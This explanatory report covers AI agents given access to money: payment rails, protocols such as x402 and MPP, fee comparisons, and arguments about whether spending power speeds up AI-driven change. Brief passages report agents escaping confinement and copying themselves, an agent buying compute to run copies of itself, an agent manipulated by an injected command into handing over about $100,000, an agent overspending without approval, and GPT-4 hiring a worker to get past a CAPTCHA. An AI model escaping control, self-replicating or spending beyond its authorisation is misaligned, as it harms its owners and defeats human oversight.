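# AI Agents with Access to Digital Money: Effects on the Pace of Change, and Possible Controls

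## What it means for an AI agent to have money

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools with little human input. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and their tools include web browsers, code editors and company databases. Since about 2024, payment companies, AI developers and cryptocurrency firms have also been giving agents the ability to pay. These agents can buy data, computing time or running shoes, and some payment products let them do so without anyone approving each purchase. Some people expect this to speed up AI and the economy around it, while others expect little to change. These predictions are hard to compare because "giving an agent money" can mean several different things.

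Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that participants had no agreed definition of "agent" and used the word for anything from systems given narrow instructions ("if I board a train, pay for it") to systems given wide discretion ("find me the best price"). Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, uses a definition from Chan and others (2023) that treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it works towards goals that nobody spelled out, acts without a person in the loop, behaves as if it had an objective, and plans over long periods.

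Suppose a market-research firm has an agent write a report on bicycle sales, and halfway through the agent finds that a dataset it needs costs $5. The firm is the principal, meaning the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts and whose money it normally spends. If the firm rents the agent from a software company that runs it, that company is the operator. How the $5 reaches the seller raises nearly every disputed question about agents and money.

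### Rails, tokens and wallets

The $5 has to travel over a payment rail, a system that moves money between parties. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026) lists card networks, Faster Payments (the British system for instant bank transfers) and blockchains as examples. Banks keep the records on the first two and can refuse a payment.

A blockchain is a ledger that a group of computers keeps jointly, with no single one in charge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that owning a bitcoin means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the ledger, which lets the owner sign that bitcoin over to someone else. Signing requires a secret number, called the private key, and the computers accept any valid signature, whoever or whatever produced it.

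A wallet is software that holds such keys. In a custodial wallet a company holds them, and in a self-custodied wallet the user or the agent does. Payment firms use the word more loosely. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents in commerce, deliberately uses "digital wallet" broadly to cover blockchain wallets, stored-value accounts and delegated card credentials. This definition is convenient for a survey, but it hides who can move the money without asking anyone, which is the most important fact for control.

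Bitcoin would be awkward for a $5 purchase because its price moves. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary currency, usually one dollar. x402 is an open protocol through which a website can charge an agent inside a web request. Allen and colleagues find that x402 and similar protocols overwhelmingly use stablecoins. The best-known stablecoins are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Although both tokens move on blockchains, these companies can and do freeze them when sanctions authorities ask.

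A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and release them when its conditions are met. For example, a smart contract could hold the firm's $5 and pay the seller only once the right file has arrived. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, stress that in most cases nobody, including the author, can alter the code once it is on the blockchain. Smart contracts are the usual way to make programmable money, which is money whose transfer can depend on rules carried out by software.

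Such rules matter more for agents than for people because payment rails are deterministic and language models are not, a mismatch central to Davidovic and Tourpe's analysis for the International Monetary Fund, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026). The same valid payment instruction always has the same result, which is often final. Language models sample from probabilities, so the same request can lead an agent to buy the $5 dataset on Monday and a $40 one on Tuesday. Davidovic and Tourpe would therefore keep the agent's choice and the execution of the payment in separate layers, with fixed rules in between.

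### From trading programs to agent wallets

Software has been spending money for a long time. Automated trading programs buy and sell securities with no person approving each order, and several participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable took them as a sign that existing law can handle payments by agents too. *SoK* does not count these programs as agents because they mostly follow fixed rules. In payments, AI helped check transactions that people had started. Davidovic and Tourpe trace this use from a rule-based program that helped American Express authorise credit in the 1980s to the neural networks that scored card transactions for fraud in the 1990s.

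That began to change in 2024, when the exchange Coinbase released AgentKit, a toolkit for giving agents cryptocurrency wallets, and the payment firm Stripe released tools for conventional payments. Marino and Juels also recount how an agent named Terminal of Truths received a wallet of joke tokens and promoted them until they were worth over $1 million. In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal announced plans to build payments into agents' work. That September, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy things inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that it asked the user to agree to each step. OpenAI had withdrawn it by June 2026 and announced a successor, ChatGPT Wallet, that November.

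### Four arrangements

The ways an AI agent can have money are better divided into four arrangements than into the two categories writers often use. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, describes those two categories as fully autonomous agents with their own wallets and human-delegated agents that act as extensions of an accountable person, and argues for a mixture. The categories don't separate who approves a payment from who is technically able to make one, and neither specifies who owns the money.

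The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve each payment. The agent finds the dataset and fills in the order, and an employee of the firm confirms it. ChatGPT Wallet works this way. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and chosen card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Fortune (2026) reported that when Visa announced its own work with OpenAI in June 2026, it expected most agent purchases to begin with a request for approval like this. The drawback is that each payment needs a person's attention, so an agent that reaches the paywall at night can't finish the report until somebody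 wakes up.

Under delegated spending, the principal sets limits in advance and the agent pays within them without asking. The firm might allow data purchases of up to $20 a day, so the $5 purchase would go through at three in the morning. A mandate is a recorded permission that states what the agent may buy, for how much and until when. Wirex (2026), a payments company, says that its agent Navoka has its own bank account, debit card and stablecoin wallet, separate from the user's. The user lists permitted merchants, countries and daily caps, and the system checks them at every card payment. The agent cannot change these limits, and any payment outside them waits for a person's decision. These are a vendor's claims about an invitation-only product, but they illustrate delegated spending well.

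Delegated spending can use any payment rail, and a product can switch to it from approval of each purchase by changing a setting. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to pre-approve purchases within spending limits, categories or periods. Limits also need interpreting. The Clifford Chance roundtable considered an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product at £202. A fixed rule would block the purchase, which may well annoy the customer. An agent with discretion might buy it anyway, and the merchant would then have to decide whether to deal with such agents.

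With agent-held keys, the agent's own software holds the private key while a person remains the legal owner of the money (whether an AI system could ever own property is a separate legal question). The agent can sign a $5 payment for the dataset, and it can just as easily sign away the whole balance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this model, in which possessing the key gives unilateral control, a poor fit for autonomous agents. Two incidents support this assessment. Marino and Juels describe an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that set out to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. In another case, an attacker obtained about $100,000 worth of ether by slipping a command to an agent. Blockchains have no equivalent of the reversals that banks can often make after a mistaken transfer.

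Agent-held keys can be hard to distinguish from delegated spending, and product descriptions often blur the difference. A smart-contract wallet can refuse a payment above a cap even when the signature is valid, and it can give the agent a temporary key that expires after an hour. If only the owner can change those rules, the agent is spending within limits, however the product is advertised. For example, Fortune (2026) describes MoonPay's shopping wallet, PayBox, as decentralised and as not depending on the company's permission for a given transaction. A buyer can learn from this description that MoonPay does not block payments, but not whether the buyer can stop one.

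The last arrangement is an agent that no identifiable person controls. Allen and colleagues call such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents" and describe two ways they could arise: someone releases one on purpose, or an ordinary agent escapes its confines and copies itself elsewhere. Some of the technology already exists. Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis, which lets developers run agents inside sealed hardware across a decentralised network. Such an agent would pay our dataset seller $5 like any other customer, but if the money turned out to be stolen, the seller would have nobody to contact.

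Munday insists that agentic AI always requires human deployment and that whoever deploys an agent stays legally responsible for it. This is a useful corrective to talk of agents with no one behind them, but a legally responsible person may still be impossible to find or unable to switch the agent off. It is uncertain how soon such agents could exist. In tests cited by Allen and colleagues, models could perform many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside computers but could not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. The tests used earlier models, so they are weak evidence that current ones would also fail.

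An AI agent that holds its own keys can still have a controller, and much confusion comes from assuming otherwise. Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". AI researchers mean acting on one's own perception and learning, while blockchain engineers mean resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, since a key doesn't make the market-research firm's agent more intelligent, and the firm can still turn off the server. The wallet does automate payments, which no longer have to wait for a person.

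### Three claims about acceleration

"Acceleration" needs the same treatment, because it can refer to agents, to their adoption or to the economy.

One claim is that access to money makes deployed agents more capable. Denton treats it as a form of "unhobbling", AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's term for changes that make an already trained model more useful without much extra computing power. An agent that can pay can hire people for tasks it does badly, or buy computing time. Denton gives the example of GPT-4, which in 2023 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. One could test the claim by giving the same model the same tasks and budget, with and without the power to spend the money directly, and comparing the results. For the bicycle report, the test would show whether direct spending improves the report,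 or is needed to produce it at all.

A separate claim is that letting agents pay speeds up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across people and firms. A business that saw little point in an agent that stops at every checkout might adopt one that can finish the purchase. Evidence for this claim would be adoption that would not otherwise have happened. The ability to pay could also slow adoption if it frightens people off. Wirex quotes a Visa survey in which only 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

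The largest claim is that the economy as a whole changes faster. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that removing human delay could speed up the circulation of capital and directly increase the velocity of money, the number of times a unit of money changes hands in a given period. But velocity is a poor measure of growth. If two agents sell the same dataset back and forth a hundred times at $5, $500 has changed hands but there is still only one dataset. Evidence that the economy is changing faster would have to come from output, productivity, prices or employment.

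One of these claims can easily be true while the others are false. Agents might get much better at research while few firms trust them to pay for anything. Or millions of shoppers might have agents buy what they would have bought anyway, which would be diffusion with no gain in capability and not much economic change. A count of agent transactions is evidence about diffusion, but rather weak evidence about the other claims.

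### An agent whose owner already pays

How much a wallet seems to change for an agent depends on the baseline. The right comparison is an agent whose owner pays its bills on account, because almost every agent in use already has someone paying monthly for its model and servers, and very often for data and software too. *The Agent Economy* (2026) holds that without financial autonomy agents "remain dependent on human sponsors", and that with it they can pay their own running costs. That change looks much larger when the baseline is an agent with no resources at all.

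If the market-research firm already has an account with the dataset's seller, the agent can log in and download the file, and the seller adds $5 to the month's invoice. The agent gets the data as fast as it would with a wallet, without holding any money or needing anyone to approve the purchase. A wallet makes a difference when the firm has no account. An agent without a wallet then has to wait for an employee to register, enter a card and perhaps take out a $50 subscription to get a $5 table.

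The time a wallet saves an agent is roughly n × u × d, where n is the number of purchases the agent needs, u is the share that existing accounts do not cover, and d is the average delay while a person arranges one of those uncovered purchases. With invented figures of 100 purchases, 20% uncovered and a four-hour delay for each, the wallet saves 80 hours of waiting. A comparison with an agent that has no resources would make the wallet seem to enable all 100 purchases, although the firm's money pays for them with or without it.

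The formula treats n as fixed, but some purchases may happen only because agents can pay. Believers in acceleration should care most about this omission. Allen and colleagues argue that very small online payments failed because people found it tiring to decide whether each item was worth a few cents, whereas an agent can decide quickly under a policy that its user sets once. If agents come to make small purchases from many unfamiliar sellers, both n and u go up, perhaps by a lot. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy extra model usage and outside services within limits that the user sets. The gain over an ordinary OpenAI bill looks slight for model usage, but it could be considerable for a service that the user has never heard of.

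Claims about a particular payment rail need the same care, so an agent with a stablecoin wallet should be compared with an agent that has a card credential. The Clifford Chance notes record the view that traditional rails do not suit the uses people have in mind for agents and that blockchain infrastructure is "likely a prerequisite". Allen and colleagues, who work on blockchains themselves, in effect argue that conventional finance can automate payments too, and that their own field has yet to show with numbers that blockchains do it better. They do accept that a blockchain ledger, unlike a card network, treats an agent's payment exactly as it treats a person's, which matters most where a bank would have refused.

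## How an agent makes a payment, step by step

To buy the $5 dataset, the market-research firm's agent has to show the seller that it may spend the money, whichever payment rail it uses. The seller has to decide when the payment is safe enough to release the file. Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins differ a great deal in who can block a payment and who can reverse it afterwards.

### Paying by card

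A card payment requires a credential, the information that lets a seller charge an account. People use the number on the card. Giving an agent this number would be unwise, since anyone who tricked the agent into revealing it could use it to make purchases. Payment companies therefore issue a token, a substitute for the card that works only under certain conditions. (This kind of token is unrelated to blockchains.) The substitute card number in ChatGPT Wallet is one example.

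Stripe has another, the Shared Payment Token. According to the developer documentation of MPP, a payment protocol that Stripe helped to write, the agent's software asks Stripe to create a token from the customer's saved card, with an expiry date and limits on its use. The seller receives the token and redeems it through Stripe. For the dataset, the firm might allow a single charge of up to $5 within the next hour, so a thief who stole the token could do little with it.

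When the seller redeems the token, Stripe sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the firm's card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and answers within seconds. If it approves, the seller releases the file, although the money usually arrives a day or more later. Stripe, the card network and the bank can each refuse the payment without the agent's cooperation.

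Card payments are also fairly easy to reverse. If the seller won't issue a refund, the firm can often still dispute the charge with its bank months later. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the seller, which is known as a chargeback. This helps a firm whose agent has paid a fraudster, but it also means that a seller dealing with an unknown agent can lose the payment long after delivering the file.

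A substitute card number works at any ordinary checkout, but a Shared Payment Token works only with sellers who have set up their systems for it. MPP's *Accept card payments* says sellers must first request access from Stripe, which our dataset seller may well not have done.

### Paying with a stablecoin over x402

Whenever a browser or an agent asks for something on the web, the server's answer includes a numeric status code. The best known is 404, for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and it lay almost unused for decades until x402 gave it a job. The protocol's technical description, Coinbase's *x402*, has twelve steps, which for the dataset come down to six:

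1. The agent asks the seller's server for the file.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms in machine-readable form: the price, the tokens and blockchains it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent chooses one of the options, signs an authorisation for $5 and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation, either by itself or through a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments, submits them to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
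5. The server prepares the file and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
6. The server sends the agent the file and a receipt.

The agent signs an authorisation to pay one recipient a set amount, which someone else then submits for payment, much like a cheque. The format comes from EIP-3009, a technical standard that the stablecoin USDC follows. According to Circle's developer guide, the authorisation contains the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which it is valid, and a nonce, a random number that works only once. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so the $5 appears as 5,000,000.

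These fields prevent most of the obvious ways to steal the payment. According to the documentation of the Avalanche blockchain, the smart contract that runs USDC records every nonce and rejects any that has already been used, so someone who intercepts the authorisation can't charge the firm twice. The authorisation also expires quickly, after 65 seconds in the sample in x402's *Exact Scheme*. Before settlement, the server or facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount, the time limits, the nonce, the token and the blockchain, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.

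A dishonest facilitator could not redirect the $5, because changing the payee or the amount would invalidate the signature. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, says that the facilitator holds no funds and that sellers don't have to use one. But a facilitator can refuse to process a payment. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes one that checks each transaction against American sanctions and declines those that involve high-risk addresses. A seller can get around this refusal more easily than a bank's, by using another facilitator or submitting the payment directly. The stablecoin's issuer can still freeze an address. On the payer's side, a custodial wallet company or a limit built into the wallet can block the payment.

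Coinbase's *FAQ* puts settlement at about one second and calls the payment "irreversible once executed". The only refund is a new transfer, if the seller chooses to make one. The seller prepares the file before the money arrives but sends it afterwards, so if settlement fails, the seller loses only the work of preparing it. If the file turns out to be empty, the firm has lost $5 and cannot dispute the payment through a bank. Most firms could accept that risk for a $5 dataset, but probably not for a $5,000 one. Coinbase mentions escrow, which a smart contract could provide, only as a possible future addition to the protocol.

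### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

Card networks have noticed x402 too. In June 2026, Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for frequent, automatic payments, "some only fractions of a cent". It builds on Agent Pay, the company's 2025 programme for letting agents use its network. The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines* describes four parts of the service. One gives each agent an identity that others can recognise, another enforces the owner's rules and spending limits, and the other two carry out the payments and guarantee that sellers are paid, whether by card, bank account or stablecoin.

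The service was still a pilot in October 2026, when Mastercard opened it to developers for early testing. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency, Hype, asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a new protein bar and approved a budget. The agent made nine payments to two providers, buying social-media research from AIsa and eight images through Cloudflare.

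All nine purchases used x402. Each provider replied to the agent's request with code 402, checked the signed voucher the agent sent, and then delivered. Coinbase supplied the wallet infrastructure that funded the agent, and the payments settled on Base, a blockchain Coinbase launched. BVNK, a stablecoin company that Mastercard had bought in August, acted as the agent's wallet and could pay sellers in ordinary currency or stablecoins. Mastercard lets sellers collect vouchers and redeem them together later instead of settling each one separately.

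Mastercard, the world's second-largest card network, used a stablecoin protocol and a blockchain to show agents making small payments. Supporters of stablecoins can fairly count this in their favour, though Mastercard kept for itself the identity checks, the spending rules and the guarantee, which it has always sold.

The demonstration is weaker evidence that agents need such a service. Nine payments to two willing partners show that the parts work together, but not how the system copes with dishonest sellers or thousands of agents at once. The saving was also small by the previous section's measure, because Hype could have opened two accounts beforehand and the agent would then have made all nine purchases without a wallet. The service would matter more for a job that needed one item from each of nine unfamiliar sellers.

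### Stripe's protocol and bank transfers

Stripe lets sellers take payments over more than one rail. Its own protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), came out in March 2026. Stripe wrote it with Tempo, a payments blockchain it had launched with the investment firm Paradigm. Stripe's *MPP* describes nearly the same exchange as x402, in which the server replies with code 402, the agent authorises the payment and tries again, and the server returns the resource with a receipt. The protocols differ in what the agent can pay with. Stripe's *Machine payments* says that sellers can take cards and stablecoins over MPP, and stablecoins over x402. Visa adapted MPP for its cards and Lightspark adapted it for bitcoin, according to The Paypers' *Paradigm, Stripe roll out AI agent payment protocol with Visa*. By September, the cryptocurrency company Ripple was adding its own tokens, according to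 Smith (2026) in *Ripple Bets on Stripe and Tempo's Payment Standard*.

This arrangement appeals to sellers because little else changes for them. MPost's *Stripe Introduces Machine Payments Protocol To Enable Autonomous Agent Transactions* reports that, according to Stripe, the money reaches the seller's existing balance in its usual currency and on the usual schedule, with the same tools for fraud prevention and refunds. If the agent paid by card, the paying firm keeps its right to dispute the charge. With stablecoins, the refund tool gives the firm weaker protection, because the seller decides whether to use it.

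Bank transfers fit this kind of exchange less well. The agent would have to get the firm's bank to send $5 to the seller's account, either through the bank's software connection or through a licensed company acting for the firm. The bank holds the money, checks the instruction and can refuse it. On an instant system such as Britain's Faster Payments, the money usually arrives within seconds, and the firm's bank generally can't get it back unless the recipient's side cooperates. A transfer is therefore closer to a stablecoin payment than to a card payment in how hard it is to reverse, although a bank at each end can investigate. The seller also has to match the incoming money to the agent's request, normally by a reference number, before it releases the file. When a licensed company sends the instruction, British and European banks usually ask the customer to approve it personally, which brings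 back the delay that the wallet was supposed to remove.

### What a $0.001 request costs

People who build these systems consider five dollars a large payment. Coinbase's FAQ suggests $0.001 as a typical price for a single request to a data service. The fees support just part of the common argument that only stablecoins can handle payments this small.

Card processors usually charge a percentage plus a fixed amount. Stripe's standard American rate for online cards has long been 2.9% plus 30 cents, though large sellers negotiate lower rates. At the standard rate, a seller who charged a card $0.001 would owe about 300 times the price in fees. Even a negotiated fixed fee of one cent would be ten times the price.

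The cost of an x402 payment is the facilitator's fee plus gas, the fee that a blockchain charges for each transaction. Coinbase's facilitator handles 1,000 on-chain transactions a month for free and then charges $0.001 for each one. Beyond the free allowance, a seller that charges $0.001 per request and settles each one separately pays all of its revenue to the facilitator. PayAI, a competing facilitator, handles 10,000 transactions a month for free and then charges the same $0.001.

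The gas may cost more than this. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 and estimated that their gas cost $355,583 in total, or about $0.0026 per payment. That is more than two and a half times the price of the request. The facilitator pays for the gas, not the agent or the seller.

This estimate is uncertain because it rests on 39 transaction receipts from a single day in June. Ling and colleagues give a range of $96,000 to $554,000 around it, or roughly $0.0007 to $0.0041 per payment. Their second estimate uses 612 receipts spread across facilitators and months, weighted by volume. It is lower, at $142,996 or about $0.0010 per payment, because gas was cheaper in the months when most of the payments took place. The second estimate is probably better, and it makes the gas about equal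 to the price.

A blockchain payment of $0.001 is too small to cover its own network fee when it settles alone. Someone has been paying the difference, and a company that covers users' fees to attract them may stop. Circle, which issues USDC and has reason to claim otherwise, says the network fee can exceed the value of a payment below one cent even on cheap blockchains. It puts the smallest sensible payment at about $0.01 if each one settles separately.

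Stablecoins have a much clearer advantage for somewhat larger payments. If a seller is willing to lose 5% of the price to fees, the smallest card payment it can accept at 2.9% plus 30 cents is about $14.30, since $0.30 ÷ (0.05 − 0.029) ≈ $14.29. The smallest stablecoin payment is 2 cents with Coinbase's fee of $0.001, and would be about 5 cents if the seller had to pay $0.0026 instead. On our $5 dataset, which falls between the card and stablecoin minimums, the seller would lose about 45 cents by card and a tenth of a cent over x402, before any cost of turning stablecoins into ordinary money. The card fee also pays for a system in which the firm can get its money back.

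### Batches and prepaid balances

All of these calculations assume one payment per request, which is rarely how people buy very cheap things. A phone company doesn't charge a card for each text message. An agent that expects to make 10,000 requests at $0.001 each can pay $10 in advance and draw on the balance, and then the comparison looks quite different:

| Way of paying for 10,000 requests | Transactions | Fees charged | Share of the $10 |
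|---|---|---|---|
| Card, one charge per request | 10,000 | $3,000.29 | about 30,000% |
| Card, one $10 top-up | 1 | $0.59 | 5.9% |
| x402, each request settled separately | 10,000 | $10.00 | 100% |
| x402, one deposit, one claim and one transfer to the seller | 3 | $0.003 | 0.03% |

The card rows use Stripe's long-standing rate, and the x402 rows use Coinbase's fee without the free allowance. Gas would add about $10 to $26 to the facilitator's costs if each request settles separately, but probably only about a cent for the three transactions in the last row.

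A card with a prepaid balance therefore costs less per request than a stablecoin that settles each request separately. Combining very small payments makes them affordable, and any payment rail allows this, so the claim that only stablecoins suit such payments is wrong as stated. Stablecoins are still cheaper when both rails combine payments, but the difference is only 59 cents for a buyer who needs $10 worth of data.

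x402 has its own way of combining payments, which x402's *Batch Settlement* explains. The agent puts money into a smart contract once and then signs a voucher with each request. The vouchers are cumulative, so the first is for $0.001, the second for $0.002 and the thousandth for $1. The seller needs to keep only the latest voucher, and it can serve each request immediately, since the money is already in the contract. From time to time it claims what it is owed, and the agent can get the unused balance back. The agent can also start a withdrawal on its own, which goes through after a waiting period (one day in the sample code), so a seller that doesn't claim before then may lose its money.

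MPP has similar sessions. In March, Davies (2026) presented them in *How Stripe MPP Lets AI Agents Pay for Your API* as an advantage over x402, which he described as making a blockchain payment for every request. x402's batches have since removed most of that difference, but sellers may be slow to adopt the newer options. When Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue in June, only 259 of about 25,000 listed resources offered "upto", the scheme in which an agent approves a maximum and pays for what it uses. Of these, 185 belonged to a single address that had never settled a payment.

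Batching also does little for an agent that buys once from each seller. By default, x402's software deposits five times the price of a request, so a $0.001 request needs a $0.005 deposit. Coinbase charges $0.001 to process that deposit, as much as the request itself. If the agent never returns, there is also a claim to process, and possibly a refund. Prepaying by card is even worse for such an agent, because it would mean leaving $10 with each of a hundred sellers to make one request from each.

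This problem matters because a wallet saves an agent the most waiting on these one-off purchases from strangers. An agent can avoid it by holding one balance that many sellers accept, which Circle offers through a service called Gateway. The buyer deposits USDC once and signs an authorisation for each purchase. Gateway then sets aside the money and credits the seller, who can deliver straight away. Later, Gateway works out the net amount each party owes and settles them all in a single blockchain transaction. Circle claims that this makes payments as small as $0.000001 practical, and that sealed hardware prevents even its own staff from moving customers' money at will.

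This arrangement doesn't require a stablecoin. A company could charge $10 to a card, let the agent spend it a tenth of a cent at a time with any seller in its network, and pay the sellers at the end of the month. But someone has to run the shared balance and persuade enough sellers to join, and the agent can buy only from sellers in the network. A stablecoin payment that settles individually can go to any seller with a blockchain address, if the payment is large enough to justify the gas fee.

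## How access to money could speed up AI-driven change

Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but was not writing on its behalf, argues that money unhobbles an already trained model. Developers have already unhobbled models by giving them better prompts, longer inputs, feedback on results and access to tools. A model that can run code, for example, can test its own program before handing it over. Denton regards money as another such tool, and it is unusually general because a model can use it to buy the others.

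An agent that can trade can also specialise, as people do. Denton's more unusual examples include an agent buying computing power to run copies of itself, or advertising on social media to change what people think of AI. He claims that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" in today's economy.

This claim is too strong if it means that agents must be able to pay for things themselves. Coding agents already write a great deal of software while their users pay all the bills. Denton's only evidence is an anecdote about GPT-4 hiring a Taskrabbit worker, and he doesn't compare agents with and without money. His mechanism is still plausible, and it could work in four ways. An agent could make purchases without waiting for a person to approve them. It could buy tools, data, computing power and the services of other agents. It could make trades too small to be worth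 a person's time. And it could hire people for physical tasks or tasks that the law reserves for humans.

### What economists expect from cheaper transactions

All four depend partly on transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market beyond the price itself. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side does what it agreed to. Most of this is human work, and they expect agents to do it for very little. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that such costs explain why firms do some things themselves and buy others.

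Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to replace people who now do the searching and haggling, such as brokers and recruiters. They also expect agents to make more things worth doing, so that people attempt things they would otherwise have left alone. They think this second effect may be more important, and it is also harder to measure because nobody records the purchases people never made.

Their list of costs leaves out payment, although they assume that agents can send and receive money. The omission is reasonable, because paying takes up little of a buyer's time. An agent could compare forty suppliers, negotiate with six of them and leave a person to make the payment. Giving the agent a wallet speeds up the purchase if that person would otherwise take hours to pay.

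Cheaper transactions need not mean more payments, either. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that agents would remove friction from markets, but point out that agents could also remove the friction that keeps firms small. Agents can share information almost instantly, and designers can in principle build them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly shift the economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. In that economy, our market-research firm and its dataset seller might be departments of the same company, and the agent could open the dataset without buying it.

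These chapters are theory and are presented as such. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare, but this largely did not happen.

### No waiting for approval

Suppose the market-research firm's agent works on a report for eight hours and spends another two waiting for an employee to approve purchases. If the firm instead lets the agent make purchases within a spending limit, the report is ready in eight hours rather than ten. This saves the full two hours only if the agent had nothing else to do while it waited and no employee had to settle any other question about the purchases.

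Let p be the share of a job's elapsed time spent waiting for payment approval. Removing all of that waiting leaves 1 − p of the original time, so the job becomes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. In the example, p is 2/10, so the limit is 1.25 times the original speed. If nine of the ten hours were spent waiting, the limit would be 10 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

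How much direct payment affects speed therefore depends largely on p, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. *The Agent Economy* calls the delay and overhead of human approval an "impossible bottleneck" for systems in which millions of agents appear and vanish within seconds, but it gives no figures for any real system. A company whose agents ask for approval could calculate p from its own logs, which record when each request is sent and answered.

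Adding up the time spent on each wait can overstate p, because an agent can often wait for several things at once. A larger job might have 20 purchases that each need a four-hour approval, plus 40 hours of other work. If each purchase depends on the one before, the agent waits 80 hours out of 120 and the limit is 3 times. If it can request all 20 approvals together, it waits four hours out of 44 and the limit is 1.1 times. In that case, a firm could get most of the benefit by asking its agent to plan ahead.

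The best argument for expecting a large effect is that p, the share of the job spent waiting, rises as agents get faster. If a better model does the eight hours of work in one hour and the employee still takes two hours to reply, waiting makes up two thirds of the job, and the limit on the speedup from removing the wait rises from 1.25 to 3.

Removing approval also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A mistaken purchase can waste time as well as money. If skipping approval saves two hours per job but a bad purchase means repeating the eight-hour job, the firm loses time on average when more than a quarter of its jobs involve a bad purchase that the employee would have caught.

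How often this happens depends on what the agent is buying. Shahidi and colleagues contrast the seller of a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, with the buyer, who may also care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things that are hard to write down. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for a partner among an unlimited number of other copies. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, even small errors in the copies leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person. It is therefore easier to let an agent buy a $5 table of bicycle sales without approval than to let it choose an office that way.

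People aren't always better than AI at catching errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by Zhong (2025) that when several decision-makers review a simple yes-or-no decision in turn, the one who corrects the most errors for each one they introduce should go last. They think that is probably still a human, but won't always be. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than AI and people together. They leave open how much efficiency firms lose by requiring a human to make the final decision.

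An agent can avoid the wait without owning anything. *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend. A company can keep its money in one place and authorize software to make approved purchases, with the payment rail chosen at the time of payment. This delegated spending removes the delay just as effectively as an agent-held key would. The PYMNTS argument is a good objection to *The Agent Economy*, which proposes that agents hold assets independently of any human, but it doesn't reduce the possible gain in speed.

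Existing accounts reduce the gain, because the agent never has to wait for purchases they cover. Activant Capital, an investment firm, concludes from its research that businesses have already solved the problems of access, identity, payment and trust for their human buyers, while consumers still lack similar arrangements. If that is right, large companies have less waiting to remove than households and small firms do.

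Some of the speed will also benefit the buyer more than the economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, expect people's assistants to bargain with each other at increasingly high frequency, as trading programs do in stock markets. When two agents try to book the last hotel room, the one that can pay without asking its owner gets it. This helps its owner at the other owner's expense, without adding to the supply of rooms.

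### Buying tools, data and computing power

Buying better inputs could change the quality of an agent's work as well as its speed. But the agent has to notice that it lacks something, find a seller, judge the offer, pay, and use what it bought. Paying is the easiest of these steps to automate, and the agent can fail at any of the others.

Tomašev and colleagues make this case for science. Answering a research question may require simulators, data and instruments that belong to different companies and universities, so agents working for one organisation would need a way to compensate agents working for another. They compare this to research funding, where reviewers judge proposals on their merits, except that agents could do it much faster and for much smaller pieces of work. A chemistry agent might buy twenty minutes on another laboratory's simulator and use the result to decide whether a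 second run is worth the price.

Payment can get the agent into the simulator within seconds, which would certainly be quicker than negotiating a collaboration agreement. But the same paper notes that experiments use materials and energy, and that some need human volunteers, who have to give their time and consent. Payment also doesn't make a cell culture grow faster.

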